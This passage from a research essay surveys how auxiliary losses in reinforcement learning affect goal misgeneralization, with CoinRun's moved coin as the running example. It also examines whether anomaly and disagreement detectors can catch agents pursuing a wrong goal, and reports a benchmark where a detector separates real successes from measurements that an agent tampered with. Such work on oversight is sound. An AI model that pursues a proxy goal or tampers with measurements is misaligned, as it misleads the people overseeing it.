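Information alone was not enough. As a baseline, Wang and colleagues fed the raw image straight into the value network. The image shows exactly where the agent is, yet this network did badly. A failed transfer test therefore does not prove that an encoder has lost information, because the information may be there in a form that is hard to learn from. The advantage of FTA may also be largely a matter of form, since sorting 32 numbers into bins cannot add information to them. (ReLU does discard some, by setting negative numbers to zero.)

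Training on reward can also produce reusable features without any of the three families of auxiliary loss. Wang and colleagues trained Rainbow, a stronger relative of DQN, on the default versions of Freeway, Space Invaders and Breakout. When they froze its encoder and trained it on other versions of these games, it generally learned better than an agent starting from scratch, even when the traffic in Freeway was heavier and faster.

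### Predicting further ahead

A smaller study separates learning speed from transfer more clearly. Fang and Stachenfeld (2023), in *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain*, trained agents on an 8 × 8 grid with a self-predictive loss and a second term that pushed the representations of random pairs of states apart. The predictive part was

‖τ(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1} − γτ(z_{t+1}, a_{t+1})‖²,

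where z is the representation, a the action and τ the network's prediction. When γ is zero, the network predicts only the next representation. A larger γ makes it predict a discounted sum that reaches further into the future.

Fang and Stachenfeld's agents all learned the first goal quickly, whatever the value of γ. When the researchers froze the encoder and moved the goal, agents with a larger γ learned the new one faster. This difference did not show up in their scores on the first goal. Predicting further ahead seems to have helped the encoder capture the overall layout of the grid, since the encoder represented opposite corners less similarly when γ was larger. But every agent had a predictive loss, so the result doesn't show how much better they did than an agent trained on reward alone.

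The researchers then kept the goal in place and scrambled the connections between squares. Agents with the predictive loss now learned more slowly than agents with only the term that pushed states apart. The disadvantage grew when the agents had spent more of their training following their own policies rather than moving at random. A predictive loss can therefore preserve patterns that depend on the agent's habits in training. In CoinRun, an agent that nearly always runs right would produce little data about what happens when it turns back for such a loss to use.

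### World models trained on one goal

Experts' habits can cause the same problem in larger world models. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained world models on recordings of experts doing one task, then tested them on other goals in the same environment. A planner received the new goal and searched for actions that the model predicted would achieve it. In the training task, Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, while in the test task, Avoid-T, it must move around without disturbing the block. Each position and action had appeared in training, but many combinations were rare or missing.

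| World model | Push-T (training task) | Avoid-T | Stack-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 84.7% | 27.3% | 46.0% |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 84.7% | 85.3% | 32.0% |
| DINO-WM | 74.0% | 11.3% | 40.7% |
| DriftWorld | 43.3% | 0% | 19.3% |
| Predictor given true positions | 92.7% | 100% | 70.7% |

*Share of planning attempts that succeeded. Stack-T requires precise contact with objects.*

LeWorldModel and the Sensorimotor World Model have the same basic encoder and predictor, and they did equally well on the training task. They differ mainly in the extra loss that prevents collapse. LeWorldModel's loss pushes its representations toward a fixed bell-shaped distribution. The Sensorimotor World Model is trained to infer the agent's action from two consecutive representations, which favors keeping information about whatever the agent controls. This probably helped in Avoid-T, where the task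 depends mainly on the agent's position and the effects of its moves, but the advantage disappeared in Stack-T. The models also received different numbers of past frames, so the extra loss may not explain the whole gap in Avoid-T.

When the predictor received the true positions instead of images, it handled Avoid-T perfectly, so the image-based models' failures there had much to do with their representations. In Stack-T, the predictor's success rate fell even with the true positions, so better encoding would not have been enough. On a task with a cube, the Sensorimotor World Model succeeded in 72.7% of attempts, while the same kind of predictor given the true state succeeded in 30.0%, which again shows that the form of the information matters.

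Nam and colleagues identify a problem with training world models on expert recordings. If the expert always moves toward the block when far from it, a model can predict the next frame correctly without using the action it receives as input. To check for this, they gave models different actions for the same state and measured how much the predictions changed. The predictions changed less in regions where the experts' behavior had varied least. A planner needs to compare the effects of different actions, so it can fail with such a model even if the model predicts the recordings accurately.

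In each of these tests, the researchers gave the planner the right goal. The results therefore measure capability under a new goal and don't show whether a model could have identified that goal for itself.

### Better routes to the same platform

Auxiliary tasks can also change an agent's behavior while the reward stays the same. *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) simulates an experiment in which a rodent has to find a platform hidden under cloudy water. The simulated pool was square. The invisible platform was always near the southeast corner, and the only landmark was a poster on the north wall. Agents trained on reward alone often swam in a loop at a fixed distance from the walls, which eventually took them across the platform. They still relied on this strategy late in training.

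The researchers added categorical tasks, such as naming the wall the agent was facing or the quarter of the pool it was in, and supplied the right answers during training. These tasks slowed early learning but led to better final policies. The agents almost stopped circling and more often used spatial strategies, such as swimming straight to the platform or checking a corner and then correcting course. Tasks with numerical answers, such as the distance to the platform, mostly had no significant effect.

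This looks like better navigation toward the same goal. Both strategies earn the reward by reaching the platform, and a direct route takes less time. Agents without auxiliary tasks also learned highly efficient strategies when the researchers gave them a larger network and based each update on 20,000 steps instead of 1,600. So the auxiliary tasks seem to have made up for limited training resources.

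The platform never moved, so the experiment did not test the agents' goals. If it had moved to another corner, the agents that circled might have found it sooner, because their loop passed near every corner. An agent that had learned a direct route would probably have gone southeast first. More spatial knowledge can make an agent reach a fixed location more efficiently, but that location may be a proxy for the intended goal.

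### Learning from experts, and learning to follow them

*Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2021) compared two auxiliary losses in a task where agents could learn by watching others. Agents had to visit three identical-looking tiles in a hidden order that changed between episodes. The first tile an agent visited always earned a reward of 1. After that, each correct tile earned another 1, and each wrong tile brought a penalty of 1.5. Experts in the same world knew how to work out the order, and every agent's color changed from red toward blue as it earned rewards.

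Without an auxiliary loss, every agent trained among experts learned to visit one tile and stop. A reconstruction loss helped agents learn from the experts, and a loss for predicting the next frame helped more. Most agents trained with the predictive loss outperformed the experts, because they waited while an expert made the mistakes that reduced reward, then followed that expert.

Ndousse and colleagues explain that a basic policy update multiplies the gradient for each action by the reward that followed. If the agent sees an expert do something useful but earns nothing in that episode, the update is zero. A predictive loss still produces an error when the network fails to predict the expert's movement, so the encoder can learn from the demonstration. Prediction has an advantage over reconstruction because the network must learn how the expert moves as well as where it is.

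Without further training, the agents also did well in new environments with new experts, including a maze with a single hidden goal. Agents trained alone with the same predictive loss transferred poorly, so the loss was not enough for good transfer without the experience of learning among experts.

This is a large gain in capability, but the agent may also learn a new proxy goal of following the expert, because following a successful expert coincided with earning reward throughout training. Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent, trained in a similar world, kept following a bot that led it into penalties. Ndousse and colleagues tested imperfect experts but left experts with different goals to future work. One of their agents also became so dependent on experts that its solo performance declined and it avoided exploring when none were present. Mixing in episodes without experts prevented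 this. An auxiliary loss that helps an agent learn from others' behavior can make both the intended task and following the expert easier to learn.

### Rewards for wrong predictions

Learning to predict its world may improve an agent for reasons unrelated to what it learns about that world. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* using Qwen2.5-7B, a language model that carried out household tasks in the text environment ALFWorld. They first trained the model to predict what it would observe after an action, giving more reward for more accurate predictions. In one control condition, they scored its predictions against observations from other moments. In another, a coin flip determined the reward.

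| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Solved within 64 attempts | Solved within 64 attempts, no action list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 1.1% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 52.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 70.8% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 74.1% |

*In the first three columns of results, the agent chose from a list of possible actions. In the last, it had to write the action itself.*

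Training on mismatched observations made the model's predictions much worse, yet its single-attempt success rate tripled. Training with the coin flip increased the number of tasks the model could solve at least once by more than training on true observations did. It also increased this number in a web-browsing environment, where the share of tasks solved within 64 attempts rose from 34.8% to 39.8%. All the trained models considered alternative actions more often and spent less time repeating themselves. In ALFWorld, with an action list, the share of steps spent in loops fell from 24.7% to between 1.9% and 3.3% for the three kinds of training in the table.

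Correct observations still made the model somewhat more reliable in a single attempt when it had an action list. The mismatched observations also came from the same environment, so the model could have learned something about that environment's typical objects and wording from them. A language model already encodes a good deal of information about kitchens and microwaves, so it has less to learn from prediction than an agent that starts with random weights. Che and colleagues cite experiments on Rubik's cubes by Gupta and colleagues (2025) that suggest the opposite. In those experiments, training on true cube states made the states easier to probe, and models with higher probe accuracy gained more from later reinforcement learning.

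The audit is still a good reason to doubt that a better score shows better knowledge of the world. Studies of auxiliary losses rarely include a condition with deliberately wrong targets. Wang and colleagues found that image shifting worked without the contrastive loss in a conventional reinforcement learner, which raises a similar doubt.

### How much is speed, and how much is information

Most of the changes in behavior look like better or more efficient learning. The water-maze agents improved with more data per update, and the audited language model improved without correct information. The evidence for retained information is strongest in Fang and Stachenfeld's grid and in Nam and colleagues' comparison of LeWorldModel with the Sensorimotor World Model, where agents or models did equally well in training but differed on a new goal. The loss affected what information those networks kept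 or how they organized it. Even then, the benefit depended on the new task, and for Wang and colleagues it depended more on the type of unit than on the loss.

None of these experiments had a redundant goal feature like CoinRun's coin. The goal was invisible in Wang and colleagues' maze, Fang and Stachenfeld's grid and the water maze. The encoders had to preserve the agent's location or the layout of the world, which is useful for almost any goal. In CoinRun, the coin is beside a wall during training, so representing the coin separately doesn't help the agent earn more reward.

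If an auxiliary loss did preserve information about the coin, the most direct benefit would be easier correction. Once the designers noticed the wrong goal, they could train a new policy on levels with scattered coins without first having to train the encoder to represent coins. The benefit might be modest, since Langosco and colleagues had success by moving the coin in just a few training levels, without an auxiliary loss. The designers would also have to notice that the agent was running past the coin before they could correct it.

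## Whether the retained information improves detection

Even if an auxiliary loss leads an agent's network to record that a coin has moved, a detector still has to use that information to raise an alarm. Detectors differ in which part of the network they read and in what they flag, so the extra information helps some of them and can make others worse.

### What each kind of detector needs

An action-uncertainty detector raises an alarm when the agent doesn't clearly prefer one action. It uses only the network's output, so moving a coin has to change the action scores before the detector can respond. If an agent gives "right" a probability of 0.95 whether or not there is a coin behind it, the detector will miss the coin, however well the earlier layers encode it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes such detectors for confusing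 uncertainty about the right answer with unfamiliarity of the input. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently call an airplane a cat, and an agent with a wrong goal can be just as confident in its actions.

A distance detector compares the current activations with those recorded in training. Deep-SVDD is one example. Another common choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

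where x is the current representation, μ is the average in training and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. This detector can notice only what the encoder has kept. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, was 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5. The network had never needed the features that separate dogs from cats.

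Keeping more features can also obscure the useful ones. In networks trained on a large set of photographs, Li and colleagues improved the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the most informative directions. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the best directions for one set of images worked less well on others.

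This effect can be large. Suppose a representation has 8 independent, normally distributed features, each with a variance of 1. In ordinary levels, D² averages 8 with a standard deviation of 4. A coin feature four standard deviations from its average adds 16, which is easy to spot. With 512 features, the standard deviation of D² is 32, so the same 16 is only half a standard deviation and is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

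However, the Mahalanobis distance is very sensitive to broken correlations. Suppose one feature records the coin, another records the wall, and their correlation in training is ρ = 0.99. When both are one standard deviation above average, they contribute 2/(1 + ρ), or about 1, to D². When the coin feature is one standard deviation above average and the wall feature is one below, they contribute 2/(1 − ρ) = 200, which would stand out even among 512 features. This sensitivity is probably the best argument for auxiliary losses. If a loss led the encoder to record the coin and the wall separately, a detector could flag a break in their correlation without any prior information about coins. But CoinRun's ordinary levels don't require the encoder to record them separately, and an unfamiliar pairing of background and floor would also trigger the detector.

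A prediction-error detector compares what a world model expected with what the agent observed. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, built one on DreamerV2. Let x be the current image, z its encoding, h the model's record of the game so far and h₀ an empty record. The detector raises an alarm when

KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)] > KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀)] − KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀,x)],

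where KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The left side is the model's surprise at the image. The right side measures how much the image helps a model that has no record of the game. If the surprise is 3 and the right side is 5 − 1 = 4, there is no alarm. If a strange image raises the last term to 4, the right side falls to 1 and the alarm goes off. Nobody has to set a threshold, which would require some idea of what novelties to expect. Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the detector on changes such as lava appearing in a grid world and cars turning invisible in the Atari game Freeway, and report that it outperformed earlier methods.

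This surprise is calculated from z, so a coin can't cause any surprise if the encoder doesn't record it. But a better representation could make a detector based on pixel reconstruction worse. Such a detector raises an alarm at a coin in mid-level if the decoder can draw coins only beside walls, because the coin produces a reconstruction error. Once the encoder and decoder can reconstruct coins well anywhere, there is no error to trigger the alarm.

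How an agent responds to an anomaly also matters. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, 2026) uses abnormal reconstructions to help an agent avoid acting on observations that are likely to be distractions. This makes sense for a faulty camera, but an agent that treated a misplaced coin as a distraction might be even more likely to run past it.

### Asking for help in 19 environments

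Danesh and colleagues compared detectors on a much larger scale with YRC-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent decides at each step whether to act or hand control to an expert. The benchmark has 3 grid worlds, 11 video games and 5 robot manipulation tasks. For each step the expert takes, the score falls by αR̄, where R̄ is roughly the expert's average reward per step and α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1, an agent that always hands over control therefore scores about zero. The researchers combined the results for several values of α into one measure.

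The YRC-Bench evaluation covered more than 2,600 trained policies from 23 methods. No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking for help at random, with a well-chosen probability, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Action-uncertainty detectors significantly outperformed Deep-SVDD in 10 environments. Trinh and colleagues had found the opposite when only the coin moved, but the CoinRun test in YRC-Bench uses harder levels instead of moved coins. An agent may well be unsure what to do in a harder level, but it can pursue a wrong goal without being unsure.

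To find what limited the methods, Danesh and colleagues replaced parts of them with versions that had access to the test conditions. Choosing among the candidate policies by their true test performance helped little in most environments, although CoinRun was an exception. Replacing the candidates themselves with policies trained in the test environment brought large gains in 10 of the 19 environments.

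These gains did not always come from better information. When a robot had to pack pairs of objects into boxes, the weakest policy trained under test conditions scored 0.83, while the best ordinary detector scored 0.73. That policy received only the agent's action probabilities, which the uncertainty detectors could also use. It did better because it had learned which patterns in those probabilities meant the agent needed help, and a richer representation would not have given the detectors that training.

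The evidence is mixed on whether images or activations work better for detection. For policies trained under test conditions, raw observations had the largest advantage in the video games and robot tasks, and a smaller one in the grid worlds, where the agent's own features already captured most of what mattered. Trinh and colleagues' Deep-SVDD did better with activations, though probably not because it recognized moved coins. In the grid world LavaGap, a version of Deep-SVDD that used the agent's activations and action probabilities performed nearly as well as the policies trained under test conditions.

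### Detecting a heavier robot

In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, Zhao (2026) found that features from a self-predictive loss can support very accurate detection in simulated robots controlled from images. The robots learned to walk or run with a normal body and then had to cope with a much heavier torso. Zhao passed short sequences of images through a frozen self-predictive encoder, separate from the controller, and fitted simple models to the features from normal conditions. These models distinguished normal from changed conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.99. With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, they detected more than 95% of heavy-torso cases at every weight tested, including weights Zhao had not used to set up the detector.

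The same encoder features made it easy to detect that something had changed, but they barely distinguished one change from another. Eight methods for telling familiar torso weights from new ones had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.67.

Correcting the robot's behavior was harder still. Retraining the walking controller for the heavier torso reduced its return with the normal body by 20.1 in one set of tests and 49.7 in another. The most successful approach left the controller unchanged and added small learned corrections to its actions when the detector recognized a known change. This raised the return by 5 to 8 points from about 26, but the robot was still failing badly, since the controller scored about 935 when only the friction changed.

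Zhao changed only the physics, and none of the changes separated an intended goal from a proxy. A heavy torso also visibly changes how a robot moves. When changes to friction or damping left the controller working well, Zhao's system treated at least 98.9% of cases as normal. A moved coin is similar in that an agent that ignores coins will run exactly as it did in training. The study also didn't compare its encoder with one trained on reward alone, so it doesn't show how much the self-predictive loss contributed.

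### Why a perfect novelty detector still gives false alarms

Suppose a CoinRun agent plays 1,000 levels, of which 300 have scenery it never saw in training and 50 have a moved coin. If the two changes are independent, 30% of the levels with a moved coin, or 15, also have new scenery. A perfect novelty detector flags every level with either change, which is 300 + 50 − 15 = 335 levels. Only 50 of these, or about 15%, have a moved coin, the change relevant to the goal.

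What the representation records changes the result:

| Recorded in the representation | Levels flagged | Moved coins caught | Share of alarms about the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery and coin | 335 | 50 | 15% |
| Scenery only | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| Coin only | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | – |

An auxiliary loss that added the coin to a representation of the scenery would produce 35 more alarms, all correct, but 285 false alarms would remain. A supervisor who checked 100 of the flagged levels would find about 15 moved coins, compared with 5 in 100 levels chosen at random. Some of those 15 levels would need no action, because the agent would have run into the coin anyway.

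An encoder that kept only the coin would be ideal, but a loss that discards whatever seems irrelevant to reward could just as easily produce the last row of the table. A better novelty detector can't solve this, because the one in this example already detects every change that its representation records.

### Looking for disagreement about the goal

Concept extrapolation learns several reward hypotheses that all fit the training data, then looks for new situations in which their predictions differ. This is more useful than checking whether a level is new, because new scenery should not matter if every hypothesis predicts the same reward there.

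The algorithm used in *CoinRun*, called ACE, was proprietary, but Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, later described a version for classifiers. Two classifiers learn to reproduce the training labels, which here would be "reward" and "no reward". They also receive unlabeled examples from the new environment. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of reward that they give to an image. The algorithm finds the k images, set A, for which (1 − p₁)p₂ is largest, and the k images, set B, for which p₁(1 − p₂) is largest. It then adds this loss to the ordinary training loss:

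(1/k) Σ_A [−log(1 − p₁) − log p₂] + (1/k) Σ_B [−log p₁ − log(1 − p₂)]

For example, suppose the two classifiers assign probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 to a picture of a coin in the middle of a level. Its score for set A is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A picture of a coin by the wall that both classifiers give 0.9 scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The algorithm selects the first picture and trains the classifiers to disagree about it more confidently. A small initial difference can grow into two distinct hypotheses this way, while both classifiers still have to fit the training levels.

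In *CoinRun*, the agent explored 50 levels with scattered coins, mainly by moving right, and saved images from the first 50 time steps without any reward. The algorithm compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two hypotheses, one corresponding to reaching the right end and the other to getting the coin. A "prudent" agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of test levels. For another agent, a person looked at one typical image for each hypothesis and picked the correct hypothesis. After 100,000 more training steps on that hypothesis, this agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. It also turned back for the coin in the level where the standard agent had kept jumping against the wall.

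This is direct evidence that disagreement can expose a wrong goal and help correct it, although a person had to provide one bit of information to settle which hypothesis was right.

Daniels and colleagues also tested ACE as a detector on a problem much like goal misgeneralization. A language model learned to predict measurements of an outcome from trusted examples, in which good measurements always meant a good outcome. In other examples, an agent might have tampered with the measurements to hide a bad outcome, and the detector had to separate real successes from faked ones. ACE came within a percentage point of the best method on one benchmark and clearly beat the baselines on another. A probe trained to look for signs of tampering did best on both, with AUROCs of 0.985 and 0.961. The researchers knew that tampering never occurred when the outcome was good, so they knew in which direction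 the two classifiers should disagree, but designers may not have such knowledge about an agent's goal.

### When the method can go wrong

Concept extrapolation needs examples in which the goal and the proxy diverge. Designers must collect these examples, though they don't need to know the right reward for them, so the method can't flag a kind of situation that is missing from the unlabeled data.

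Designers also have to assume a minimum rate of disagreement, which determines k. Daniels and colleagues found that ACE worked poorly when the true rate was below the assumed minimum. The coin has moved in 5% of the 1,000 levels above. If designers assumed at least 10%, the algorithm would try to make its classifiers disagree in 100 levels, at least 50 of which had the coin in its usual place. The researchers suggest trying several minimum rates and choosing the highest that doesn't sharply increase the loss on held-out data, but they call their rule for this somewhat ad hoc.

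The classifiers may also disagree about something irrelevant. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that the disagreement can be over any unrelated feature, as long as both classifiers still fit the training data. If 300 levels have new scenery and only 50 have a moved coin, one classifier could learn to predict no reward whenever the background is new. That disagreement would not reveal the wrong goal, and a person shown the two hypotheses would have no good choice.

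Related methods are sensitive to the same conditions. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studied two of them, DivDis and D-BAT. DivDis worked best when the intended feature and the misleading one disagreed in half of the unlabeled examples, and D-BAT when they disagreed in all of them. At other rates of disagreement, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Training more than two hypotheses did not meaningfully improve results.

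### What disagreement requires of the representation

Reward hypotheses that take an agent's frozen activations as input can disagree only about differences those activations preserve. If the encoder represents every level with a moved coin exactly like some ordinary level, no two hypotheses that fit the training data can disagree about the coin. An auxiliary loss that preserved information about the coin would make disagreement possible. This is a stronger reason to preserve information than novelty detection provides, because new but irrelevant features need not cause an alarm when the detector relies on disagreement.

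The distinction also has to be easy to use. In DivDis, the hypotheses are linear classifiers that share one set of features. Benoit and colleagues found that switching from the best combination of architecture and pretraining to the second best reduced accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. They could also control which of two types of network learned the intended feature, and which did no better than guessing, by changing the unlabeled data. So the network's existing tendencies still influence which second hypothesis it finds.

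In the successful CoinRun experiment, however, ACE used images of the last two frames, with a bar added to show the agent's action, rather than the agent's representation. A designer who can train a separate reward classifier on images may not need to give the agent an auxiliary loss. The loss would matter more if the monitor had to use the agent's activations, for instance because training a second large vision network would take too much compute.

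### The comparison nobody seems to have made

No published study appears to have trained agents with and without an auxiliary loss, in an environment known to produce goal misgeneralization, and compared how well a detector detects the wrong goal. The claim that auxiliary losses improve such detection is therefore untested.

Several related studies vary something other than the auxiliary loss. Trinh and colleagues compared detectors on an agent trained with reward alone. Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed the training objective and the choice of levels, and Brown and Young changed the sequence of goals across 298 agents. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, detects goal misgeneralization by using agents that choose actions with a decision tree, a series of if-then rules that a person can inspect for signs of a wrong goal. This method doesn't require interpreting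 activations, but it doesn't show whether an auxiliary loss would make them more informative.

To test directly whether the retained information improves detection, researchers could give the same detectors access to the activations of each CoinRun agent proposed earlier for probing. The test levels should vary the scenery and the coin's position independently, to show whether a detector responds to the coin or to any change. Researchers should compare detectors at the same false-alarm rate and count an alarm only if it comes while the agent can still reach the coin. Comparing these detectors with one trained on raw images would show whether the agent's activations add anything.

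The researchers would also have to check whether the auxiliary loss changed the agents' behavior. If it made an agent pursue the coin, there would be no wrong goal to detect, and a low number of useful alarms would be a good result. The fairest comparison would be between agents that still run past the coin.
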